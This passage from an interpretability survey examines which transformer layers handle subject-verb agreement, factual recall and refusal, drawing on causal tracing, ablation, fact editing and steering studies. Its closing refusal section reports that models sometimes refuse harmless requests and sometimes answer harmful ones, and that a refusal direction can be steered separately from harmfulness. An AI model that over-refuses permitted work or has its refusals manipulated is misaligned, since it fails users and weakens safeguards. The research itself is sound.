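Ablation tests the model itself, but the remaining units may make up for the missing one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. Three attention heads help write the correct name, and the margin between the names is 2.57. Removing all three heads changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups at once does 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each separately. Ablating one group at a time therefore makes both look much less important than they are.

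Compensation varies with depth. In Chinchilla 7B, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits after an ablation in the middle of the network. Few layers remain to compensate for an ablation near the end. After an ablation in the last layer, only the final rescaling can compensate. If removing a contribution shrinks the stream, the rescaling enlarges what is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed this rescaling effect. Ablation may therefore understate the importance of middle layers compared with the last ones.

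Researchers disagree about how compensation works. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads are removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units are always active and lower the answer's margin. They asked four instruct models whether statements were true or false, while gradually weakening and then reversing the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most. As they did so, later units lowered the margin less, roughly in proportion, and eventually raised it. One neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the margin by 5.7 in the intact model and raised it by 8.7 when the reversal was strong enough. A late neuron with a large activation difference may therefore be lowering the margin of the answer the model gives.

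The replacement value also matters. Suppose a neuron averages 21 on plural prompts and 19 on singular ones. Swapping one average for the other moves the neuron by 2. Setting it to zero moves it about ten times as far, to a value it may never take in normal use. Zeroing pushes the neuron far past its singular value on plural prompts, and further from its plural value on singular prompts. Ahmad and colleagues therefore treat zero, mean and swap interventions as different doses of one treatment, and point out that with zero or mean ablation the dose depends on the data rather than on the experimenter's choice.

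Even an accurate ablation result doesn't show what a unit does. Removing the L5 head from the eight-layer example eliminates the full margin, although the head only passes the signal on and neither detects the subject's number nor chooses the verb. Swapping the whole stream instead of a single unit has a similar limit. Copying the final position's stream after the last layer from one prompt to the other transfers the answer in any model, because only the logit computation remains. The informative result is the earliest layer at which such a swap works.

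### Which measure the argument needs

The second premise of the argument from the layer counts to a universal pattern is that the selected neurons are the circuit that makes the distinction. Supporting this premise requires measuring total effects at every position, including the subject's, and testing the selected neurons as a set, as Arora and colleagues do. They set everything outside the set to its average and check that the margin survives, then ablate the set and check that the margin disappears. Direct effects would be enough to support the narrower claim that these neurons determine the next word, but activation differences don't establish either claim.

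The choice of measure also affects the apparent depth in real models. *Faithfulness to Refusal* compared selection methods and found that attribution methods concentrated on early and middle layers, while two scores that depend on weight size leaned increasingly towards late layers in the same models. Neither score is an activation difference, but the result shows that one score can be concentrated in late layers while another is concentrated earlier.

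Successfully steering a model doesn't settle the location either. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located 652 facts in GPT-J by restoring activations layer by layer after corrupting the subject's name, then tried to overwrite each fact by editing a single layer's weights. Editing achieved more than 96% of the intended change at every layer they tried except the last. At the sixth of the model's 28 layers, the usual choice for such edits, success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with how much restoring that layer had recovered the fact. Being able to change a behaviour by intervening somewhere is therefore weak evidence that the model normally produces it there. This also applies to Herring and colleagues' steering of refusal, although they turned existing neurons up or down rather than writing new facts into the weights.

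The best argument for activation difference is that it needs only forward passes and no chosen output. Every causal measure above needs a margin such as logit(are) − logit(is). Subject-verb agreement has an obvious margin, but a refusal can begin with "I can't", "I'm sorry" or many other phrases, and a base model that rarely refuses gives little to measure. Activation difference works in all these cases, and neither misleading gradients nor compensation affects it.

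There is also some evidence that looking for large differences can help find neurons that matter. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed their most important neurons because true and false statements separated most sharply there. Reversing the signal of these one or two neurons in each model removed 53% to 57% of the model's total effect. All were in the middle or later part of the network, but none was in the last three layers.

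Activation difference is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist neurons. Swapping each of 200 selected neurons takes only 200 runs per pair of prompts, so it is practical to test them causally when a suitable output exists. But such a test will miss a neuron like the one in L1 if the ranking left out the subject's position.

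## Grammatical agreement: detecting the subject's number and choosing the verb

Subject-verb agreement is the easiest of the three contrasts in the layer counts to check, because researchers have used causal methods to trace it through several models, at both the subject's position and the final position. Yao and colleagues published the most detailed of these studies in October 2026. Their main model, Pythia-1b, has as many layers (16) and MLP neurons as Llama-3.2-1B, the smaller of the two models in the layer counts.

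### A circuit in Pythia-1b

The prompts follow templates such as "The guard near the doctors". The second noun is singular in some prompts and plural in others, so its number doesn't predict the correct verb. Yao and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for "is", "was" and "has" with those for "are", "were" and "have", and call the average log ratio the agreement gap, G. In Pythia-1b the gap is 3.48, which makes the correct verb typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Changing the subject's number changes the gap to −3.48.

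They judge a proposed circuit by two quantities:

necessity = (G − G_avg) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_flipped)

G_avg is the gap when the circuit's units are fixed at their average values, G_swap is the gap when they take their values from the prompt whose subject has the other number, and G_flipped is the gap on that other prompt. A necessity of 100% means the model no longer prefers either verb form without the circuit. A sufficiency of 100% means swapping the circuit's activations shifts the verb preference as much as swapping the noun does.

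Their circuit consists of one attention head, L13 H7, and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons are at the subject, in layers L1 to L12, and eight are at the final position, four each in L14 and L15. Fixing the circuit's activations at their averages cuts the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping its activations moves the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83% (5.77/6.96). Using the same head with every MLP neuron in those layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raises necessity to only 83% and sufficiency to only 88%.

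The ten neurons at the subject detect plurals. Their average activation is close to zero on singular nouns and on words that aren't nouns, and between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural nouns. The earliest, in L1, averages −0.12 on singular nouns and 1.80 on plural ones, so the model separates the two by its second layer. L13 H7 then carries the subject's number to the final position, and a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for its whole effect. The eight neurons in L14 and L15 respond to the head's output and raise or lower the scores of particular verb forms.

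Eight of the 18 neurons in the Pythia-1b circuit (44%) are in the last three layers. For agreement, Herring and colleagues found 82.5% in those layers in the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B and 80.5% in the base version, which is the closer comparison because Pythia-1b is a base model. But they recorded only the final position, where the studies agree, since all eight of the circuit's neurons at that position are in the last two layers. The overall percentages differ because the circuit also includes ten neurons at the subject, all in earlier layers.

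The 44% figure depends on where Yao and colleagues chose to look, so it doesn't estimate how agreement neurons in general are distributed. They wanted a small circuit for one route through the model, the one that uses L13 H7. Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel within each layer, so the L13 MLP can't use what an L13 head has just written, and any neuron that reads from this head must be in L14 or L15. They also added a few candidates by hand, pruned the set from 21 neurons to 18, and left out neurons at the preposition, which also carry some of the signal. They excluded the L0 MLP at the subject because ablating it badly damaged the model's predictions, whereas ablating the L5 MLP there did no harm. They suggest that L0 may construct the number feature. Whatever the scope, any route from the subject must begin with units that come before the head.

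Yao and colleagues' measurements also help explain why the layer counts contain no early neurons. They give each neuron's average activation for singular and for plural subjects, and the difference between the two is the measure Herring and colleagues rank by. Four of the five largest differences among the 18 neurons are at the subject: 3.66 in L9, 3.41 in L5, 2.96 in L12 and 2.92 in L8. The other, 2.94, belongs to a late neuron in L14. Six of the ten subject neurons have the largest difference in their layer. The comparison is rough, because the averages at the subject come from short phrases such as "The guards" and those at the final position come from full prompts. Still, a ranking by raw difference could probably have found these early neurons if it had included the subject's position. In this circuit, then, the early neurons are missing from the counts more because of the choice of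 position than because the measure is sensitive to scale.

Of the circuit's eight neurons at the final position, three push towards the correct verb and five push against it. Fixing those five at their average activations widens the gap by 24.7%. The last-layer neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has a similar effect, lowering the margin of the model's own answer.

The circuit works on sentences not used to select it. Its sufficiency is 80% to 89% when a relative clause separates subject and verb, and 82% on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia articles. It drops to 42% when an adverb follows the second noun, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons in L14 and L15 specialise in predicting a word directly after a noun phrase. If so, which late neurons respond to number depends partly on the last word of the prompt, even though the grammatical distinction is the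 same.

### How the circuit changes during training

Pythia's developers saved copies of the models throughout training, so one can check whether agreement always worked this way. At step 512 of 143,000, Pythia-1b chose the singular verb whatever the subject and got both prompts of a pair right less than 2% of the time. By step 2,000 it got 99% of pairs right. The circuit behind agreement changed a great deal after that, although accuracy changed little and ended at 94.8%.

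At step 2,000, two heads in the last layer, L15 H7 and L15 H2, carried most of the signal. L13 H7 had overtaken them by step 18,000. By the end of training, it scored 67% on the lower of necessity and sufficiency, while L15 H7 had fallen from 49% to 4%. The neurons that had fed L15 H7 came to feed L13 H7. The number of neurons at the subject needed to reach 50% on both measures also fell, from about 555 at step 2,000 to about 31 at the end of training.

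Pythia-1b chose the verb in its late layers from the start, but neurons at the final position became important only after it could already do the task. No layer follows L15, so no MLP neuron in Pythia can use the output of its heads. Early in training, those heads must have affected the verb's score directly. The attribution scores fit this. At step 2,000, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject scored about five times as high as the highest-scoring neuron at the final position. By the end of training, the neuron at the final position scored 1.7 times as high as the one at the subject.

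Yao and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten training runs of Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model, each with a different random seed. All ten learned agreement by step 2,000, with a median accuracy of 96.9%. In the eight runs without training instabilities, the number of subject neurons needed to reach 50% fell from 345–766 to 6–58. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs. The new head was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

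At the end of training, the leading head was in L16 in two runs and in the last layer, L23, in another. The average was L19.8, a relative depth of 0.86, almost the same as L13 in Pythia-1b (0.87). Late transport is thus typical of these models, but the layer where it happens differs by as much as seven layers between runs with the same architecture.

### Early nouns and late verbs in Llama 3.1 8B

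Arora and colleagues studied agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 458,752 MLP neurons. For each of four kinds of sentence, they used 300 pairs to select neurons and 40 to test the selected set, called a circuit. A perfect circuit would preserve the whole margin between the verb forms when working alone, and removing it would eliminate that margin. Circuits of about 200 neurons, selected by their RelP scores, came close to meeting both criteria.

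To compare layers, they used another attribution method, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between a unit's values on the two prompts. The highest-scoring MLP neurons were spread more evenly over the model's depth than any other kind of unit they tried. But when they scored the individual numbers in the vector that each MLP adds to the residual stream, the top units were concentrated in the last two layers. The model, sentences and scoring method were the same, so whether agreement looked like a late-layer function here depended only on the choice of unit.

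"More evenly" is relative, however. For prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues list 100 top-scoring neurons by position, counting a neuron again if it matters at a second position. Sorting that list by layer gives these counts:

| Position | Neurons | Layers | In the last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("secretaries") | 14 | L12 to L25 | 0 |
| Preposition ("near") | 4 | L15 to L19 | 0 |
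| Final position ("cars") | 82 | L18 to L31 | 46 |

The last three layers contain 46% of the list, 4.9 times the 9.4% expected from an even spread. In the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, the corresponding ratio for activation differences is 4.3. The list supports late-layer concentration in agreement better than the original counts do, because it is based on estimated effects on the output.

In this model, the late arrival of the subject's number can't fully explain why the neurons that affect the verb are concentrated in the last layers. The first listed neurons at the final position are in L18, which leaves 14 layers where such neurons could appear. If they were spread evenly over those layers, 21% would be in the last three, but 56% are.

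The counts don't measure each position's importance, though. If the signal passes through one neuron at the subject and then through ten at the final position, all eleven are counted for the same effect, even though the ten together are no more important than the one. What the neurons respond to is better evidence. One in L17, listed at the subject, fires on plural nouns in several languages, and one in L29, listed at the final position, fires before forms of "be", also in several languages. Arora and colleagues conclude that middle-layer neurons generally encode the noun's number and very late ones the verb's.

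The sentences come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. It used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations down into features. In sentences with a relative clause, some features detected the subject's number, others marked the start of the clause and helped move information about the number to its end, and a third group promoted a singular or plural verb. Fewer than 100 features explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues also attributed much of that difference to the choice of unit. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, which earlier studies had treated as neurons.

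### When the number reaches the final position

Neurons at the final position can respond to the subject's number only after attention has brought it there. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, located this step in three Gemma models by swapping activations between singular and plural prompts. In Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers, swapping the residual stream at the subject in early layers changed the predicted verb. The information moved to the final position in layer 13, mostly through head 7.

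In Gemma, each layer's MLP runs after its attention, so neurons in L13 can use the head's output immediately. The L13 MLP has the largest direct effect of any MLP in the model, and one neuron accounts for most of that effect. Its activation is positive for plural subjects, which promotes "are" and "were", and negative for singular subjects, which promotes "is" and "has". MLPs in L14 to L16 add to the effect. The choice of verb therefore happens fairly late in Gemma 2B, but the most influential single neuron for it is two layers before the last three begin.

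The head writes the subject's number along one direction in the residual stream. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using English sentences. When they added it to or subtracted it from the head's output on Spanish sentences, the model switched between singular and plural Spanish verbs. The final position thus receives the subject's number in a form that doesn't depend on the language, and later neurons turn it into a particular word.

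GPT-2 Small appears to move the number earlier. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, searched each attention and MLP block for a small set of weights whose outputs cluster by the subject's number, then removed that set to see whether agreement suffered. It suffered most in the attention block of L6, halfway through the model, while removing random sets of the same size did no harm. Together with the studies of Gemma and Pythia, this gives the following depths:

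| Model | Layers | Main route to the final position | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | L6 attention | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | L13 H7 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | L19 H3 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | L22 H6 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-410m, ten runs | 24 | L16 to L23 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | L13 H7 | 0.87 |

In GPT-2 Medium, the same search found no decisive circuit for agreement. Removing the selected weights caused small drops at the attention blocks of L7 and L18 and no large drop anywhere. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks compute the subject's number redundantly. A search that removes part of one block at a time would miss this redundancy. The result suggests that some models may not rely on a single layer for agreement.

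The evidence on GPT-2 Small isn't entirely consistent either. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) found that three of the four most influential heads were in L11, the last layer. But the subjects were names directly before the verb, such as "Alice", and the model chose the right form only 63% of the time on the basic version of the task, so this is weak evidence about how a model produces correct agreement.

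Lepori and colleagues also found that the models first extract a noun's number in the earliest MLPs, in L0 of GPT-2 Small and in L0 and L1 of GPT-2 Medium. Removing the relevant weights reduced agreement accuracy nearly to chance, while removing random weights from the same block of GPT-2 Small had little effect. These results support the suggestion that L0 constructs the number feature in Pythia-1b, and the controls make them more convincing than results from ablating a whole MLP.

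The distance between subject and verb also matters. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) swapped single units in several sizes of GPT-2, where a unit is one number in a layer's vector rather than an MLP neuron. When the verb came directly after the subject, the effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When even one word came between them, the effects peaked at L0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the end. Units at the subject's position would produce this pattern, because every layer there can contribute when the model predicts the verb from that position, but what the last layer adds there cannot affect the verb if other words follow the subject. In models with random weights, the effects after L0 were close to zero, so the later peaks come from training.

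This matters for the layer counts because the agreement prompts used to produce them are unknown. If the prompts were as short as "The keys", the final position was the subject, and a single column both detected the number and chose the verb. If they resembled "The keys to the cabinet", the counts began only after the number had arrived from the subject's position. A head like L13 H7 in Pythia-1b, delivering the number around L12, would produce the abrupt pile-up near the end of Llama-3.2-1B, but nobody appears to have looked for one in the Llama model.

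Grammatical agreement only partly supports the claim that transformer language models tell content apart mainly in their final layers. Models usually choose the verb form in about the last quarter of their layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B the neurons that affect this choice are most numerous at the very end. But models detect whether the subject is singular or plural much earlier. In those where researchers have looked for the source of this information, it was in the first layer or two. Repeating the layer counts at the subject's position in Llama-3.2-1B would test whether that model also detects number early.

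## Factual recall: retrieving a fact and saying it

A model can choose between "is" and "are" using only information in the prompt, but to continue "The capital of France is", it must supply a fact the prompt leaves out. Recall therefore has an extra stage, in which the model uses its weights to get from France to Paris. This could happen at "France", at the final position, or as an attention head moves information from one to the other. The layer counts for capital cities can't show which, because Herring and colleagues recorded only the final position.

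### Causal tracing and the two sites

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every layer and position of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, with a method they called causal tracing. It takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first is an ordinary run, in which they save all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third run has the same noise, but they restore the residual stream at one layer ℓ and one position i to its value from the first run, and let all later layers respond. The effect of that state is

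effect(ℓ, i) = P(Seattle | noise, state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

This is a total effect in the sense used earlier. (Meng and colleagues call it an indirect effect, and use "total effect" for the whole drop that the noise causes.)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state had large effects in two regions. The late site is at the final position in the last layers. Meng and colleagues considered it unsurprising, since the model is about to turn the state there into its prediction. The early site is at the last token of the subject, the first position where attention can combine information from the whole name. Its effect peaked at layer 15, about a third of the way through the model, where restoring one state recovered 8.7 points, almost half the drop.

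Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the early site, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the final position, attention mattered more. They also restored a state at the subject while holding the MLPs there at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. The lower states therefore acted through the MLPs in the layers above them, and the higher states already included those MLPs' contributions. This is better evidence that the MLPs help retrieve the fact than the size of their effect alone.

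The method isn't precise about layers, though. Hase and colleagues point out that researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once (ten in one of their examples), so the results can peak across several layers even if the model recalls the fact in one or two.

### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

Causal tracing finds states that can restore the answer, but it doesn't show when information moves between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking attention from the final position to selected earlier ones. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

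In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music" and the remaining words give the relation, which determines the kind of answer needed. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final position thus receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

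By that time, the stream at the subject's last token contains a lot of information about the subject. Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as though the model were about to predict a word there, and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, after common words were removed, almost half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at this position reduced that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

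The model retrieves much of this information at tokens that come before the prompt specifies which fact to recall. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so nothing computed at "Music" can depend on "is owned by". But in "The capital of France is", "capital" comes before "France", so the model could retrieve Paris specifically at "France".

Geva and colleagues call the next stage extraction. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer added to the final position a vector whose highest-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. At least one MLP layer did so in 31.3%. The answer's average rank in the subject's representation was about 1,000, so the heads weren't simply copying the most prominent word from it. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. About 150 heads contained such links,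 mostly in layers 24 to 45.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that scoring an intermediate stream against the vocabulary only approximates what the stream contains, particularly in early layers. The blocking results don't depend on this approximation, and they also place the transfer in the middle and upper layers. In GPT-2 XL, then, extraction happens later than retrieval but is spread over much of the upper half of the model. Attention heads do most of the extraction, and the layer counts leave them out.

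### From Dallas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B

The harder question about capitals that Arora and colleagues used shows the stages at the level of neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scored neurons at all positions by how much they contributed to the five highest logits. After removing 12 neurons that are active on almost any prompt, they found 257 with high scores. They picked out 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups:

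| Group | Layers of its neurons | Top answer changed when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | L0, L5 | Yes |
| State | L0, L2, L4, L19, L21, L21 | No |
| Capital | L3, L4, L13, L16, L19, L20 | Yes |
| Texas | L6, L21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | L17, L21, L23, L23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | L30, L31, L31 | Yes |

Eight of the 23 neurons are in the first quarter of the model's 32 layers, one is in the second, 11 are in the third and three are in the fourth. The three in the fourth quarter favour the word "Austin" and are all in the last three layers, where an even spread would put about two. The earliest neurons for Dallas and Texas are in L0 and L6. This looks very different from the capitals result in the layer counts, where the last three layers of the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B hold 86.5% of the selected neurons.

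But the two percentages aren't comparable. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions, written by a language model, were particularly meaningful. A neuron that helps produce many different words would be hard to describe and easy to leave out, and late layers could contain many such neurons. The hand-picked list can therefore show that relevant neurons exist in early and middle layers, but not what share of all 257 are there. The labels are also approximate. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is words ending in "un".

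Arora and colleagues found causal evidence for the groups by multiplying each group's activations by its own factor between −4 and 4. This steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", in a way that fitted the group's label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The test used one prompt, and a factor of −4 is far outside normal use, so the results are clearer evidence of what these neurons can do than of how much they normally contribute.

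A second test used 50 questions and varied the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079, between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model must therefore have the state available in some form, and this neuron, at a relative depth of 0.74, helps determine whether the model names the state or its capital.

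In this example, neurons that favour capitals in general are in L17 to L23 and neurons that favour one particular capital are in L30 and L31, so the last layers have a narrower role than telling content apart. If that division is typical, comparing questions about capitals with questions about something else should show differences in the third quarter of the layers as well as at the end. Comparing France with Italy should show more of the differences at the end, where the model favours "Paris" or "Rome". The layer counts could come from either kind of comparison.

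### Country–capital heads in GPT-2

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied simpler questions about capitals and placed more of the retrieval itself in late layers. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, they gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", combining 15 templates with 15 countries. The two attention heads with the largest positive direct effects on the answer were L9 H8 and L10 H0, at relative depths of 0.82 and 0.91 in the 12-layer model. Both attend mainly to the country and carry its name to the final position.

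L9 H8 also does part of the lookup. Given a country's embedding, before any layer has processed it, the head's weights produce the names of some capitals. When Lv and colleagues decoded the stream at the final position layer by layer, the country became prominent at L9 and the capital overtook it at L10, after the MLP. They used a regression to split that MLP's output into rescaled copies of the heads' outputs and a remainder. The remainder pointed from the country towards the capital, so they describe the MLP as applying a function that turns a country into its capital. The regression is less direct evidence than their swaps of the heads' outputs.

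On this account, the model retrieves "Paris" in its late layers at the final position, rather than at "France". This seems to conflict with the evidence for an early site, but Lv and colleagues used a different method. They searched for direct effects, which only units at the final position can have, so their search couldn't have found MLPs at the country's position.

The difference in results may also come from the facts tested. Geva and colleagues also tested extraction using the subject's early-layer representation. Extraction became up to 50% less frequent, so some heads could still extract the answer without most of the early processing. A common country name that is a single token may need little enrichment, whereas a longer or rarer name has to be assembled before the model can retrieve facts about it. That would explain both sets of results, but testing it would require comparing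 countries and rarer subjects in the same model with the same method.

GPT-2 Small's last layer makes the correct answer less likely. Its attention heads promote common words such as "and", and its MLP moves the residual stream towards an average token. Removing both influences raised the capital's probability from 5.53% to 25.93%. Lv and colleagues found the same suppression in the other models they tested, up to Llama-2 7B. The late neurons in Pythia-1b that make the correct verb less likely have a similar effect.

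### Other model families, languages and images

The early site also appears in models outside the GPT family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model knew. The models included Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, the two architectures from the layer counts. In both, restoring early-layer activations at the subject's last token recovered the answer. These architectures therefore show late-layer concentration when activation differences are ranked at the final position, but an early site when total effects are measured at the subject.

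In the early layers of GPT and Llama models, the MLPs mattered most. In Qwen models, early attention had large effects as well. But when Choe and colleagues restored the stream while keeping selected layers' outputs in their noisy state, Qwen looked much like Llama. Keeping the MLP outputs noisy removed 84% of the recovery in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 8% and 11% for attention. In a third test, which set five consecutive layers' outputs to zero, early attention again appeared important in most Qwen models, and also in Llama-3.2-3B.

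Choe and colleagues trust the third test most, because when only some of the attention is disrupted, information can take other routes through the rest. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. But the result could have a simpler explanation. Without early attention, the last token of a name can't receive information from the name's other tokens, so recall would suffer even if the MLPs stored all the facts. The tests give conflicting results about attention and MLPs, but none of them places the site at the subject in the last layers.

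In multilingual models, the early site is less consistent. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found early MLP effects at the subject in EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM, even with English prompts. The late site appeared in all three models and involved MLPs as well as attention. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the MLPs often produced the answer without an attention layer producing it first. In some models, then, MLPs at the final position do part of the extraction, and neuron counts could capture that part.

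Fierro and colleagues also copied the final position's residual stream from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. The results suggest that what the model retrieves about the subject is largely independent of language. In EuroLLM and XGLM, the final position first represents the relation and only later the output language. The apparent independence from language matches the subject-verb agreement results in Gemma, where the subject's grammatical number reached the final position in a form shared by English and Spanish.

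Models that accept images can help test whether the early layers are necessary, because an image can delay the model's recognition of the subject. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared 14 such models with language models given the subject's name in text. They kept only questions for which the image model had correctly identified the subject, but 11 of the 14 still did worse with the image. LLaVA-MORE-8B answered 23% of questions correctly, compared with 41% for Llama 3.1 8B, the language model it was built from.

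All the text models examined had both an early site at the subject and a middle-to-late site at the end of the prompt. When the subject was an image, the three LLaVA models examined had only the later site. In these models, probes could reliably identify the image's subject only from the middle or late layers, after the residual stream had passed the early MLPs. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy, probes worked well from the early layers and both sites were active.

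Venhoff and colleagues then copied early MLP outputs from the text models into the LLaVA models. This recovered 35% of the accuracy gap, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. The difference supports a causal role for the early MLPs, but most of the gap remained. The LLaVA models also answered some questions without an active early site, so later layers can apparently retrieve some facts, though fewer.

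### Whether edits show where a fact is

Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one middle-layer MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the MLP had stored the original fact.

Hase and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J succeed at almost every layer, regardless of where causal tracing locates the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. They also changed the task to resemble causal tracing, for example by editing the model to give the right answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing then explained about 3% more of the variation, still too little to help in choosing a layer.

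Their data also show that the early site is an average across facts. Tracing placed many of the 652 facts outside the range of layers that editors usually target, some in the first three layers and others around layers 16 to 20 of 28. A model may retrieve facts at different depths, even when they come from one dataset.

The objection is stronger against using tracing to plan edits than against tracing itself. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact even though only some do, so an edit elsewhere can override what the model retrieves. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can supply an answer, while tracing shows where the unedited model carries information about it. Hase and colleagues also conclude that the two methods test different things, and they still regard tracing as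 informative about where the unedited model carries this information.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* with a more demanding test of edits. They agreed that choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often worked no better than training the whole model. They argued that such methods favour components that extract an answer over those that look it up, so they located the lookup stage separately. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer and selected the MLPs where probe accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they first found the components that affected the answer directly, then the MLPs that affected it through those components.

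The researchers edited equal numbers of weights at the different locations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They then tried to recover the old answers by asking multiple-choice questions and by retraining the models on half of the edited facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the lookup MLPs held up better than edits at the locations found by tracing. This helps explain why edits succeed at almost any location, since changing the extraction stage can alter the model's answer to one prompt while leaving the fact available to other prompts.

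*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits made mainly of MLPs, which dominate factual knowledge, tend to stay in place as training continues, while attention-based circuits move. It proposes this as the reason that locating components first helps with removing facts but not with other kinds of training. This would explain when located components stay useful as targets, but it doesn't show that tracing is a good guide to editing individual facts.

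### Which stage of recall is late

The last layers' clearest role in factual recall is to favour a particular word, as the "say Austin" neurons in L30 and L31 do. Extraction usually happens earlier, from around the middle of the model to shortly before the end. In most of the models tested, retrieval begins earlier still, in early or middle layers at the subject's position. GPT-2 Small, however, appears to look up at least some capitals in L9 and L10 of its 12 layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, early MLPs at the subject strongly affect recall, so the late neurons in the capitals count can't be the whole mechanism for telling facts apart.

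## Refusal: recognising harm and producing the refusal

An instruct model that declines a harmful request may both detect that the request is harmful and raise the scores of the words that begin a refusal. These two processes don't always occur together, since models sometimes refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words and sometimes answer harmful ones. If the processes depend on different layers, refusal has no single depth, and the refusal rows of the layer counts could reflect either process.

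Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by using cases where the two did not match. They recorded the residual stream of instruct models at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the prompt, after the chat template's closing markers. At the first position, harmful requests that the model had answered lay closer to harmful requests it had refused. At the second, they lay closer to harmless requests it had answered. The stream therefore grouped requests by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model would refuse them at the second.

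Subtracting the average stream of one group from that of another gives a direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they are the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. They also asked models whether a request could cause harm. Shifting the stream along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer, while shifting it along the refusal direction generally didn't. In a discussion of the work, they described the refusal direction as mostly carrying the tendency to output refusal words, and left open whether models also represent the idea of declining.

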